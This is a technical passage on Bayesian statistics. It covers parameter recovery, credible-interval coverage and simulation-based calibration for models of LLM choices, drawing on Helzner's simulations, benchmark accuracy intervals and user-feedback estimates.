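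Grids become impractical when a model has many parameters. Helzner's small design has 12 free parameters, counting only the non-redundant parts of β, and a grid with three values of each would have 531,441 combinations. A practical compromise is to put α on a grid and draw the other parameters from the prior.

The last option is to simulate from the parameter values estimated from real data. Wilson and Collins recommend matching the range of these estimates once the data have been collected, since poor recovery outside it may not matter. But the estimates may be wrong. For example, if the inverse temperature is capped at 5 during fitting, true values taken from the estimates can't exceed 5, so the experiment can't show what the model would estimate for an LLM whose true value is 50.

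Even without a cap, estimates have the wrong spread. Suppose a researcher fits the toy model to many LLMs whose θ values follow the prior, then uses the estimates as the true values in a recovery experiment. The real θ values would give a correlation of 0.71. Posterior means are less spread out than the real values and give 0.58, while the raw observations are more spread out and give 0.82.

### Helzner's 50 replicates

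Helzner ran 50 replicates on the small simulated design, drawing the true parameters from the default priors. The estimates of α followed the true values with little average bias, and 45 of the 50 credible intervals contained the true value. The estimates showed some shrinkage, as they were too low for the largest values of α and too high for the smallest. The intervals became much wider as α increased. Helzner concludes that α recovers well over most of the prior range, though less precisely in its upper tail.

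How precisely the sensitivity α must be recovered depends on the comparison a researcher wants to make. *Parameter Recovery Analysis*, a companion report on the same kind of experiment, uses 25 problems per replicate. Suppose each problem had two options with known expected utilities 0.5 apart, close to the typical gap between the best and worst options in this design. The standard error of α from the choices alone would be about 0.8 when α = 1 and 1.5 when α = 5. So 25 choices can usually separate an α of 5 from an α of 0.5, but can't reliably separate 0.5 from 1. The default prior covers a wide range of α, so recovery looks better on a plot than it would for LLMs with similar sensitivities.

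Recovery was worse for β and δ. Their intervals were wide and narrowed more slowly than those for α as the number of choices grew. *Parameter Recovery Analysis* links the problem to α, because choices that are almost random or almost perfectly consistent contain little information about the size of utility differences.

The errors in β and δ were also correlated across replicates, as would be expected from the trade-off between beliefs and utilities. Helzner measured the correlation between the errors in one entry of β and in the first utility increment. The sign of this correlation changed with the true α used in the simulations, so Helzner treats it only as an illustration that the errors are coupled.

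Individual entries of β are a poor target in any case, because adding the same number to all three entries in a column changes no choice. The data therefore carry no information about the average of those three entries, and its posterior stays the same as its prior, with mean 0 and variance 1/3. However many choices the researcher simulates, the RMSE for a single entry can't fall below √(1/3), or about 0.58, and the correlation between estimated and true values can't exceed about 0.82. *Parameter Recovery Analysis* scores all 15 entries separately, so part of the error it measures would remain at any sample size. Scoring the differences between rows, or the outcome probabilities they imply, would be a fairer test.

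### More choices or different choices

If δ recovers poorly, a researcher might collect more choices of the same kind or add lotteries with stated probabilities, which make δ identifiable. *Adding Risky Choices* compared these options using a separate set of 50 replicates for each, and says in a caption that lotteries "dramatically" improve the recovery of δ. Helzner's later study, which used 100 replicates and a more careful comparison, doesn't support that description.

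The later study has four conditions. "Ordinary choices" here are those between options described by features, as in the insurance task:

| Condition | Ordinary choices | Lottery choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In each replicate, Helzner drew one set of true parameters, simulated 50 ordinary choices and 50 lottery choices from it, and fitted the model to each of the four subsets. The conditions were therefore paired, with the same simulated chooser in all of them. Without pairing, one condition might by chance get more choosers with a high α, whose larger errors could hide a real difference between the conditions or create a false one.

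Comparing A with B shows the effect of doubling the ordinary choices. Comparing B with C shows the effect of replacing half of them with lotteries while keeping the total at 50. The ranges in parentheses are 90% bootstrap intervals:

| Comparison | Parameter | RMSE | Width of credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | α | 27.1% lower (15.0% to 38.5% lower) | 14.0% narrower |
| B to C | α | 8.1% higher (22.0% higher to 6.8% lower) | 1.4% wider |
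| B to C | δ | 0.3% lower (4.0% higher to 4.5% lower) | 0.8% narrower (0.6% to 1.2% narrower) |

To get a bootstrap interval, Helzner resampled the 100 replicates with replacement 10,000 times, recalculated the effect each time, and took the middle 90% of the results. The interval measures how much the estimated effect might change with a different set of 100 simulations. It doesn't cover other designs, because all the replicates used the same options and lotteries.

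Doubling the number of choices reduced RMSE by close to the amount theory predicts. When the data dominate the prior, error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices, so doubling the choices should cut it by about 29%. The credible intervals narrowed by only half as much. One likely reason is that RMSE depends heavily on the few replicates with a large α, while the median interval width describes a typical replicate, in which the prior still has a lot of influence.

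The lottery result for α is inconclusive because the interval includes both a modest improvement and a substantial loss. Helzner therefore reports no detected advantage and doesn't claim that the two kinds of choice are equally informative. The comparison also assumes that the same α governs both kinds.

The interval for δ does narrow, but far too little to matter. An interval 0.800 wide would shrink only to about 0.794. The narrowing occurred in 72% of replicates, and a test on the paired differences gave a p-value of about 0.000001. Helzner used random lotteries and suggests that better-chosen ones, such as the coin flip described earlier, might narrow the interval more.

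Researchers could also narrow the intervals for δ with a tighter prior. *Parameter Recovery Analysis* warns that this adds assumptions instead of data, and that a wrong assumption would bias the estimates.

### Errors that recovery can miss

Researchers usually judge recovery by eye, from a plot of estimates against true values. In the toy model, such a plot could lead them to prefer a wrong posterior. Suppose a programmer types a prior standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, while the true values still come from the intended prior. The posterior mean becomes 0.8y, so at θ = 2 it averages 1.6, which is closer to the truth than the correct posterior mean's average of 1. The correlation between estimates and true values stays at 0.71, and the average bias stays at zero.

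Only the RMSE gets worse, rising from 0.71 to 0.82. With 50 replicates, an RMSE has a sampling error of about 10%, so the difference could easily be chance. In a realistic model, the researcher also wouldn't know what RMSE a correct posterior should give.

Recovery also can't reveal a mistake that appears in both the simulator and the fitted model. Helzner uses separate programs for the two, which helps catch a typing error in one of them. But if both contain the same wrong formula, the estimates can still match the true values.

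The simulated choosers follow the model exactly. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario for this reason, since real behaviour probably comes from a more complicated process than any model describes. In Helzner's preliminary runs with LLMs, for example, the order of the options affected the choice. Helzner dealt with this position bias by presenting each problem in several orders. The simulated choosers have no such bias, so good recovery doesn't show how much it would distort α.

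## Coverage of credible intervals

Recovery experiments mostly judge point estimates, but researchers also report intervals, such as α lying between 38.6 and 89.7. Coverage is the share of replicates in which the interval contains the true parameter value. To measure it in a recovery experiment, the researcher also computes a 90% credible interval in each replicate and counts how many of these intervals contain the value that generated the data.

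### Why exact intervals are right on average

Suppose the true values come from the prior, the data come from the model, and the software computes the posterior exactly. Then 90% credible intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. To see why, let C(y) be the interval that the researcher gets from data y. Averaged over the prior, its coverage is

$$\int\!\!\int_{C(y)} p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta\, dy = \int p(y) \left[ \int_{C(y)} p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta \right] dy = \int p(y) \times 0.9\, dy = 0.9.$$

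The left-hand side follows the simulation, which draws θ first and then y. The first step uses Bayes' rule, p(y | θ) p(θ) = p(y) p(θ | y). The term in brackets is the posterior probability inside the interval, which is 0.9 by construction for every dataset. Equivalently, as Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) note in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, the true value and a draw from the exact posterior have the same distribution for any given data. The rank tests of simulation-based calibration use this fact to check intervals of every width at once.

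The proof holds even when the dataset is small, the posterior isn't normal or the parameter isn't identifiable, so even the intervals for β in the insurance design should have 90% coverage. If measured coverage differs from 90% by more than chance would explain, one of the premises must be false: either the simulator and the fitted model differ, or the sampler isn't drawing from the posterior.

Checking coverage at a single credible level is a fairly weak test. In the toy model from the previous section, the mistyped prior raises the coverage of 90% intervals only to 92.6%.

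### Coverage at one parameter value

The average can hide large differences between parameter values. In the toy model with one observation, the 90% interval is y/2 ± 1.16. If the researcher fixes θ and simulates only y, the coverage is:

| True θ | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 25% |

Shrinkage causes the decline. When θ = 2, the interval's centre averages 1, so its upper end averages only 2.16. The interval misses θ whenever y is below 1.67, which happens 37% of the time. Coverage averaged over the prior is still 90%, because about 70% of the prior lies within 1.05 of zero, where coverage exceeds 90%.

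More data reduces the differences. With nine observations, coverage at θ = 2 rises to 85%, and with 100 it is 89.5%.

### An LLM in the tail of the prior

Coverage can depend heavily on the prior, as the earlier example of 30 perfect choices shows. If the LLM's true α is 50, it takes the better option all 30 times in 99.9% of replicates, so nearly every replicate gives the same interval with a given prior. Helzner's default prior gives an interval of 10 to 39, which excludes 50, and the insurance prior gives 16 to 86, which includes it. Coverage at α = 50 is therefore close to 0% with Helzner's prior and close to 100% with the insurance prior.

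Both priors still give 90% coverage on average. The default prior produces an α above 50 only about once in 22,000 draws, so its poor coverage of such values hardly affects the average. An LLM with an α of 100 would make the same 30 choices, and neither interval would contain its α.

In the insurance task, Helzner reports posterior medians of α between 53 and 73 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, at five sampling temperatures. These values lie in the upper tail of the insurance prior, between its 90th and 96th percentiles. The effect on coverage depends on how far the data outweigh the prior. In Helzner's LLM fits, the posterior standard deviation of log α is 0.21 to 0.29, compared with 0.75 in the prior. If log α behaved like θ in the toy model, with a posterior one third as wide as the prior, the coverage of a 90% interval would fall only modestly, from 92% at the prior median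 to 86% at the highest of Claude's medians.

The prior on β creates a larger risk, because the estimate of α depends on which gaps in expected utility are likely under that prior. If Claude's true gaps were half as large as the prior implies, the estimate of α would be roughly half its true value. A posterior standard deviation of 0.25 for log α gives a 90% interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction, so the interval would usually miss the true value. More choices wouldn't help, because β isn't identifiable in this design. Helzner refitted the model with three other priors on α, and the conclusions about sampling temperature held up, but he didn't vary the prior on β.

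### Which kind of coverage to want

The argument for averaging over the prior is that the researcher sees the choices but not α, and wants to know how often the interval contains the true α among all the cases that could have produced those choices. An exact posterior gives this frequency correctly for every dataset, as the bracketed term in the proof shows.

In the toy model, the interval y ± 1.64 has 90% coverage at every parameter value, but it is 41% wider than the Bayesian interval. It also contains the true value only 58% of the time among replicates with y close to 3, because an observation that high usually includes some positive noise.

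However, average coverage over the prior is relevant only to the extent that the prior describes the real values of α. The insurance prior rests on Helzner's judgement, so real values may not follow it. A study also usually concerns particular LLMs. If one of them has an α far in the prior's tail, repeating the study with the same prior and design will repeatedly produce the same kind of miss. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, note that practitioners often want less shrinkage than Bayesian inference recommends, partly because of this concern about coverage. They aren't fully convinced that the concern justifies adjusting an exact posterior.

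The disagreement matters less if researchers use coverage averaged over the prior to test whether the software computes the right posterior, and coverage at fixed parameter values to test whether the prior and design suit the LLMs in the study. For Claude, the second test would mean fixing α at values such as 50, 75 and 100, and trying values of β that give smaller gaps than expected under the prior.

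### How many replicates a coverage estimate needs

Each replicate either covers the truth or misses it, so the standard error of measured coverage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

where p is the true coverage and N is the number of replicates. For p = 0.9:

| Replicates | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 4.2 |
| 225 | 2.0 |
| 900 | 1.0 |

Simulating more choices in each replicate doesn't reduce this error. Only more replicates do.

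Coverage in Helzner's recovery experiment was 45 out of 50, or exactly 90%, but a 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 79% to 96%. A method with a true coverage of 85% would do at least as well 22% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated method would miss between two and nine times in about 94% of such experiments. The result rules out badly wrong intervals where the default prior puts most of its probability. It provides almost no evidence about high values of α, which the default prior rarely produces.

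Helzner ran 20 replicates for each combination of LLM and task at the scale of the real study, and describes them as reassurance against gross miscalibration. Even that is generous, because intervals with a true coverage of only 75% would still contain the true value at least 18 times out of 20 in about 9% of experiments. Detecting a small error takes far more replicates. For the mistyped prior in the toy model, the gap between 92.6% and 90% coverage would reach two standard errors only after about 550 replicates.

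### Intervals on small benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, also measured the coverage of intervals for a simpler quantity, an LLM's true accuracy on a benchmark. They drew 100 accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They repeated the experiment five times to confirm that chance had little effect on the results.

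The usual 95% interval is the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem. With 100 questions, it contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often on smaller benchmarks. When an LLM answers every question correctly, the interval has no width because the estimated standard error is zero. With a uniform prior, 20 correct answers out of 20 give a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 0.999.

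The Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at every size. The proof above guarantees this because the simulated accuracies came from the uniform prior. This agreement therefore confirms that the calculation is correct, but doesn't show that the intervals are better for real LLMs. The Wilson interval, a frequentist formula that uses no prior, also performed well.

Bowyer and colleagues report a more informative test in an appendix, where they kept the uniform prior but drew the true accuracies from narrower distributions, such as one centred on 0.83. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small benchmarks, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. Fixing the true accuracy at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 gave similar results.

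These tests cover only priors that are broader than the distribution of true values, which is the safer kind of mismatch. In the toy model, coverage of 90% intervals rises to 96% when the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, but falls to 54% when the standard deviation is 3. A researcher who is unsure where an LLM's α lies therefore has a good reason to choose a broad prior.

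Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions, such as several about one passage of text. Only the Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size. Choice data can also be grouped. For example, Helzner's 300 choices per condition come from about 100 problems, each shown in three orders, but the model treats all 300 as independent given the parameters. If an LLM's three answers to a problem are more alike than the model implies, the intervals for α will be too narrow.

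### Intervals from sparse user feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, estimate the share of an LLM's answers that are good from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which only some users give and dissatisfied users give more often. They took a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4 and counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as good, which made the true share 0.625. Then they hid the scores and simulated feedback. Satisfied users responded 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond.

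The coverage study kept the answers, scores and topics fixed and simulated the feedback 50 times, with new response rates each time. Two of the models gave very different results:

| | Model with informative priors on response rates | Model that ignores satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 95% intervals that contained the truth | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Median width | 0.398 | 0.057 |
| Median error of the posterior mean | 0.053 | 0.263 |

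The second model assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often. Its posterior is narrow but almost always far from the true value, because the simulated users violate that assumption.

The first model's intervals contained the true share in all 50 replicates, and Morandi and Viswanathan give a 95% interval of 92.9% to 100% for its coverage. This result applies only to one true share, 0.625, and one set of answers. The posterior mean was below the truth in 45 of the 50 replicates, so the model is biased at this value, and coverage could differ at another true share. The priors also match the simulator closely. The prior for the response rate of satisfied users is centred on 7%, the middle of the simulated range. The study therefore shows that the method works when the researcher has a good idea of how users respond.

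Wide intervals alone would not have been enough for coverage. A third model allowed response rates to vary in the same way but had weak priors on them. In the main experiment, its interval ran from 0.14 to 0.53, about as wide as those of the successful model, and still missed 0.625. Each topic has two counts, the number of responses and the number of positive ones, but three unknowns: the share of good answers and the two response rates. The priors therefore have to supply the missing information, as they do for α and β in the insurance design.

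### Is over-coverage a fault?

Some over-coverage at a single parameter value is normal for a Bayesian interval. In the toy model, 98% coverage at θ = 0 offsets 63% coverage at θ = 2. But if the average coverage over the prior is above or below 90%, something is wrong with the simulation or the computation.

Over-coverage is usually less harmful than under-coverage, because it leads researchers to claim too little. Some frequentist methods over-cover in order to guarantee at least the stated coverage at every parameter value, but their intervals can be too wide to be useful. Bowyer and colleagues compared two simulated LLMs using intervals based on Fisher's exact test, which has this guarantee. With three questions, 43.5% of the intervals were infinitely wide, so they always contained the true value but ruled nothing out. With 100 questions, 1.9% were still infinitely wide.

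Less extreme cases matter too. When the data dominate the prior, halving the width of an interval takes four times as much data, so an interval twice as wide as necessary wastes three quarters of the data. The user-feedback intervals may be somewhat too wide. They typically extend about 0.2 either side of the centre, or 3.8 times the median error, whereas the ratio would be 2.9 for a calibrated normal posterior. In an LLM study, over-coverage may lead researchers to miss a real difference in α between two LLMs.

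### Widening intervals that are too narrow

If the intervals are too narrow because the software only approximates the posterior, one remedy is to widen them until their simulated coverage is right. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to find the widening factor. Both begin by drawing true values from the prior, simulating a dataset from each draw and running the approximate method on each dataset.

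The first way tries many factors and picks the one that gives, say, 90% intervals a coverage of 90%. The second computes a z-score in each replicate:

$$z = \frac{\text{true value} - \text{posterior mean}}{\text{posterior standard deviation}}.$$

If the posterior is exact, the z-scores have a standard deviation of 1. If their standard deviation is 3, errors are typically three times as large as the posterior implies, so the researcher widens the posterior for the real data by a factor of 3, keeping its mean fixed.

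Cai and colleagues tested both on the toy model by deliberately making the posterior three times too narrow. The z-scores gave a factor of 3.083, close to the correct value of 3. The next table compares the coverage that theory predicts for the narrow posterior with the coverage they measured after the correction:

| Stated level | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 95.1% |
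| 90% | 42% | 90.9% |
| 80% | 33% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 18% | 47.5% |

Searching for a factor separately at each level gave similar values, from 2.98 to 3.17. The z-score method needs no search and is more stable at very high levels, but it doesn't work if different levels need different factors.

In a second example, Cai and colleagues used a fast approximation for a standard model of coaching effects in eight schools. They found that intervals for the overall mean effect had to be widened by a factor of about 2.5 to contain the truth as often as they should, although a factor of about 2 would have matched the width of the accurate posterior. The extra width was necessary because the approximate posteriors were also off-centre, by an amount that varied between datasets. The widened intervals were still off-centre, and wider than they needed to be.

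The method also assumes that the model is correct, handles one parameter at a time, and gets coverage right only on average over the prior, so the interval for a particular LLM may still be wrong. Drawing the true values from the posterior for the observed data would focus the correction on the relevant range, but even an exact posterior would then look miscalibrated. It would be better to stretch log α than α, because stretching α can produce negative values.

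Widening the intervals also can't fix poor coverage in the tail of the prior when the posterior is exact. Coverage averaged over the prior is already correct, so the procedure returns a widening factor of about 1 and leaves the interval for an LLM with an unusually high α nearly unchanged. Improving coverage for that LLM requires a different prior, or problems with smaller gaps in expected utility.

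## How simulation-based calibration works

Researchers use simulation-based calibration (SBC) to test whether their software computes the posterior of the model they meant to fit. SBC records where the true value falls among draws from the posterior. This checks intervals of every width together, whereas a coverage study checks one kind of interval, such as the 90% credible interval.

### Why every rank is equally likely

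A researcher draws a true value θ* from the prior and uses θ* to simulate data y. θ* is then also a draw from the posterior given y, by the same use of Bayes' rule as in the coverage proof.

The software now fits the model to y and returns L independent draws. If it works correctly, these draws and θ* are L + 1 independent draws from one distribution, and nothing sets θ* apart from the others. When the researcher sorts them, θ* is equally likely to land in any position. Its rank, the number of posterior draws below it, therefore satisfies

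$$P(\text{rank} = r \mid y) = \frac{1}{L+1}, \qquad r = 0, 1, \dots, L.$$

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, reach the same result by calculation. Let p be the posterior probability below θ*. Since θ* is itself a posterior draw, p is uniform between 0 and 1. Each of the L draws falls below θ* with probability p, so the rank has a binomial distribution, and averaging over p gives

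$$\int_0^1 \binom{L}{r} p^r (1-p)^{L-r}\, dp = \frac{1}{L+1}.$$

Like the coverage result, this holds for any dataset and any shape of posterior, and it also holds for any L. A correct posterior gives uniform ranks, but some wrong posteriors do too.

### The procedure, with nine draws

1. Draw true values from the prior, simulate choices and fit the model, as in a recovery experiment. (Posterior SBC, a variant, draws the true values from the posterior for the real data.)
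2. Keep L roughly independent draws from the fit.
3. For each parameter, count the draws below the true value.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3, with the same design, until there are N replicates, and check whether the N ranks of each parameter are uniform from 0 to L.

Suppose L = 9 and the true α in one replicate is 1.4. The nine posterior draws, sorted, are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.7, 1.9, 2.3 and 3.1. Five of them are below 1.4, so the rank is 5. This single rank is uninformative because all ten ranks from 0 to 9 are equally likely. Over 1,000 replicates, each rank should occur about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 9.5.

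### Uniform ranks and correct coverage

The interval from the lowest to the highest of the nine draws, 0.6 to 3.1, contains the true value whenever the rank is between 1 and 8. If the ranks are uniform, this happens 80% of the time. In general, the interval from the i-th lowest draw to the j-th lowest contains the true value for ranks i to j − 1, so its coverage is

$$\frac{j-i}{L+1}.$$

With L = 99, for example, the interval from the 5th draw to the 95th has 90% coverage.

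The reverse also holds. Suppose this formula gives the correct coverage for every interval between two draws and for the open-ended intervals below the lowest draw and above the highest. Then each open-ended interval, and each interval between neighbouring draws, contains the true value with probability 1/(L + 1). Each of these intervals corresponds to exactly one rank, so the ranks must be uniform.

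Checking only the 90% interval uses much less of this information, because it just counts the ranks in the middle 90% of the range. If a posterior's 90% intervals miss the true value 10% of the time but always on the same side, their coverage is still 90%, even though too many ranks fall at one end of the range and none at the other.

### From quantiles to ranks

Statisticians had been testing software with simulated parameters and data for some years before SBC. In 2004 John Geweke proposed a sampler that alternates between drawing parameters from the posterior given the current data and drawing new data given those parameters. If the posterior step is correct, the parameters follow the prior in the long run. But Talts and colleagues point out that the parameters and data in this loop are strongly correlated, so the sampler moves slowly and it is hard to know when it has run for long enough.

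Cook, Gelman and Rubin, in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles* (2006), replaced the loop with separate simulations. In each simulation, they computed the share of the posterior below the true value. Across simulations, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the posterior is exact. They then converted the shares to z-scores and applied a chi-square test.

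The flaw is that a share estimated from L draws can only be 0, 1/L, 2/L and so on up to 1, and the z-score for a share of 0 or 1 is infinite. This happens in a fifth of all replicates with nine draws, and in about two in a thousand with 999 draws, which is still enough to ruin the test. Talts and colleagues applied the method to a linear regression that Stan is known to fit very accurately, and the histogram of shares wrongly suggested a serious error. Part of the distortion came from correlation between the draws, which Gelman had acknowledged in a 2017 correction. SBC avoids the discreteness problem by comparing ranks with the discrete uniform distribution, which is exact for any L.

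Talts and colleagues justified SBC by noting that the average of exact posteriors over simulated datasets equals the prior. Geweke's method tests that property, but Modrák and colleagues show that SBC tests a different one. They construct some posteriors that satisfy only the first condition and others that satisfy only the second. The derivation above doesn't require averaging over datasets, because the ranks are uniform for each y separately.

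### Correlated draws and ties

SBC assumes independent draws, but successive MCMC draws are correlated. In the extreme case, all nine draws are almost identical, so the true value is above or below all of them, and its rank is 9 or 0. Milder correlation produces smaller spikes at both ends of the histogram, even when the chain samples from the right posterior.

The usual remedy is thinning, or keeping only every k-th draw. A common choice for k is the number of draws divided by the effective sample size, so k is 4 for a chain of 4,000 draws with an effective sample size of 1,000. When a model has several parameters, Talts and colleagues use the smallest effective sample size, and run the chain longer if fewer than L draws would remain. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, tried three ways of measuring effective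 sample size on artificial chains, and all three brought the rate of false alarms close to the intended 5%.

If the deviations persist after thinning, the chain is probably not exploring the posterior properly. Thinning makes sense for computing ranks, but it discards information, so medians and intervals are better estimated from the unthinned draws.

Draws can also tie with the true value when a parameter has only a few possible values, as in a model where an LLM follows one of several numbered strategies. Suppose the true value is strategy 2, and of nine draws, three are strategy 1, four are strategy 2 and two are strategy 3. Counting only the draws below the true value gives a rank of 3, but doing this every time would push the ranks down. Modrák and colleagues instead choose the rank at random from the tied positions 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which makes the ranks uniform again when the posterior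 is correct.

### Reading the histogram

When the ranks aren't uniform, the shape of their histogram suggests what is wrong. The next table assumes a normal posterior and a large L, and shows the percentage of ranks in each fifth of the range:

| Computed posterior | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Flat |
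| Half the correct standard deviation | 34 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 34 | U |
| Twice the correct standard deviation | 5 | 26 | 39 | 26 | 5 | Inverted U |
| Mean too high by half a standard deviation | 37 | 23 | 18 | 14 | 9 | Downward slope |

If the posterior is too narrow, the true value often falls above or below most of the draws, so the extreme ranks are too common. If it is too wide, the true value tends to fall near the middle of the draws, so the middle ranks are too common. If the draws are too high, the true value tends to lie below most of them, so low ranks are too common and the histogram slopes down from left to right. It slopes up if the draws are too low.

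Talts and colleagues produced a U shape by drawing true regression coefficients from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 and fitting the model with a prior standard deviation of 1. The computation was accurate, but for the wrong prior. A sampler whose draws are too narrowly spread can also produce a U shape, so the researcher still has to find the cause.

The model of coaching effects in eight schools, mentioned earlier, produces a sloped rank histogram. In one way of writing this model, the posterior narrows sharply where the differences between schools are small. Stan's sampler has trouble exploring that narrow region, so its draws for the size of those differences are too large. When Säilynoja and colleagues ran 500 replicates, the true values had too many low ranks. On one dataset, an older version of R-hat was 1 and a newer one was 1.02, only just above the usual threshold. ArviZ's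 *Simulation-based calibration checking* explains that convergence diagnostics can signal a problem but don't give the direction or size of the resulting bias.

"Too wide" here means wider than the correct posterior, which may itself be very wide. A posterior that the data barely inform can still be exactly calibrated, so an inverted U is not the characteristic sign of weak identification. Helzner (2026) mistakenly describes it that way in *Simulation-Based Calibration* and corrects this in his later paper.

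SBC is particularly useful when a model is hard to code but easy to simulate. Modrák and colleagues give an example from the Stan user forum, where a user wanted to estimate a set of probabilities in increasing order. Stan had no built-in type for this. Of three attempts to construct one, two passed SBC and the third failed because it used an exponent of K − 1 instead of K, the number of probabilities. It passed once the exponent was corrected. The error had made the estimates only somewhat biased, and Modrák and colleagues think an informal look at the results would probably have missed it.

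### Testing for uniformity

Even a perfect posterior gives an uneven histogram, because N is finite. With 999 replicates in 20 bins, each bin should hold about 50 ranks, and any given bin has a 99% chance of holding between about 33 and 68. The chance that at least one of the 20 bins falls outside this range is about 18%.

A chi-square test combines the bins into one statistic,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{b} \frac{(O_b - E_b)^2}{E_b},$$

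where O is the observed count in each bin and E the expected one. With 20 bins, a value above 30.1 is significant at the 5% level. The statistic ignores the order of the bins, so a steady slope scores the same as those counts in shuffled order. For this reason Talts and colleagues found that the test did not perform particularly well for SBC, where errors tend to produce a few regular patterns. They prefer to look at the histogram, with around 20 replicates per bin.

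The result can also depend on the number of bins. Säilynoja and colleagues show a sample of 250 values that stays within the 95% limits with 20 bins but falls outside them with 50. They recommend plotting the empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF), which needs no bins. At each point z between 0 and 1, the ECDF gives the share of ranks in the lowest fraction z of the range. If the ranks are uniform, it follows the diagonal, apart from random variation. Subtracting the diagonal makes small deviations easier to see. Posterior draws that are too high then produce a hump above zero, and a posterior that is too narrow produces a hump above zero on the left and a dip below it on the right.

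The plot needs a band to show how much deviation chance allows. At any single point z, the number of ranks at or below it has a binomial distribution with N trials and probability z, so a 95% interval is easy to compute. But a curve has many points, and a correct one would leave such a band somewhere much more than 5% of the time. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore widen the intervals as follows:

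1. Simulate many sets of N uniform ranks.
2. For each set, find the point where its curve is most extreme by the binomial distribution, and record the tail probability there.
3. Set the pointwise level so that 95% of the simulated curves stay inside the band everywhere.

The result is a simultaneous band. In tests with 100 ranks, it detected most kinds of non-uniformity about as well as the specialised test recommended for each. It was slightly weaker when the ranks bunched in the middle, as they do when a posterior is too wide.

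### How large an error SBC can detect

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is an older way to test an ECDF. It uses only the largest vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal, and its 95% band has the same half-width everywhere:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2N}}.$$

This gives ±0.136 for N = 100 and ±0.043 for N = 999. For a normal posterior, the deviation that each kind of error causes can be calculated and compared with these bands:

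| Error in the computed posterior | Largest deviation | Outside the band at N = 100? | Outside the band at N = 999? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the correct standard deviation | 0.161 | Yes | Yes |
| Mean too high by 0.1 standard deviations | 0.040 | No | No, but close |
| 10% too narrow | 0.025 | No | No |
| Toy model with the mistyped prior | 0.020 | No | No |

When the posterior has half the correct standard deviation, 24.8% of the true values fall in the lowest 8.7% of the posterior, which gives the deviation of 0.161. Even 100 replicates will usually reveal an error of this size. Chance affects whether any one curve leaves the band, but a posterior that is 10% too narrow would usually pass with 999 replicates, because the band doesn't shrink to 0.025 until there are about 2,800.

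This test is weak partly because its band is too wide near the ends, where errors in the posterior's width are easiest to see. With 999 replicates, the standard error of the ECDF is 0.016 in the middle but only 0.007 at the 5% point, so a half-width of 0.043 is 2.7 standard errors in the middle and more than six at the 5% point. When the posterior is 10% too narrow, 6.9% of the ranks fall in the lowest 5% of the range. That excess is 2.8 standard errors, which is still inside the band. The bands of Säilynoja and colleagues get narrower towards the ends, so they are better at detecting this error.

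The chi-square test is also more sensitive here, despite its faults. With 999 replicates and 20 bins, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a posterior that is 10% too narrow, because the excess ranks are concentrated in the two outermost bins. The chance would be less than 20% if the posterior were only 5% too narrow.

A test aimed at one kind of error can detect that error even more often. Counting how many of the 999 intervals at the 90% level contain the true value would detect the posterior that is 10% too narrow about 97% of the time, but it would almost never detect a mean that is too high by 0.1 standard deviations. The chi-square test would detect that bias about 40% of the time, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test more than half the time. These figures support the suggestion by Talts and colleagues to report several summaries, each sensitive to one expected type of error.

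### Helzner's 999 replicates

*Simulation-Based Calibration* applies the method to Helzner's model on the small simulated design, with 25 problems and the default priors. One version of the model uses only choices between options described by features, and the other adds 25 lottery choices. Each version has 999 replicates. Each fit uses a single chain, with 1,998 warm-up steps to tune the sampler and then 3,996 draws. Helzner keeps every fourth draw, which leaves 999 per fit, so a rank can take any of 1,000 values.

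The chi-square tests use 20 bins:

| Parameter | Without lotteries | With lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| α | χ² = 19.76, p = 0.409 | χ² = 26.17, p = 0.126 |
| δ₁ | χ² = 11.63, p = 0.901 | χ² = 16.56, p = 0.620 |
| δ₂ | χ² = 11.63, p = 0.901 | χ² = 17.92, p = 0.528 |
| β (15 entries) | 15 have p > 0.05 | 14 have p > 0.05 |

The results for α are good evidence against large errors in its posterior, such as intervals half as wide as they should be, but weaker evidence against small errors. By the calculation above, a posterior that was 10% too narrow would pass this test about one time in five.

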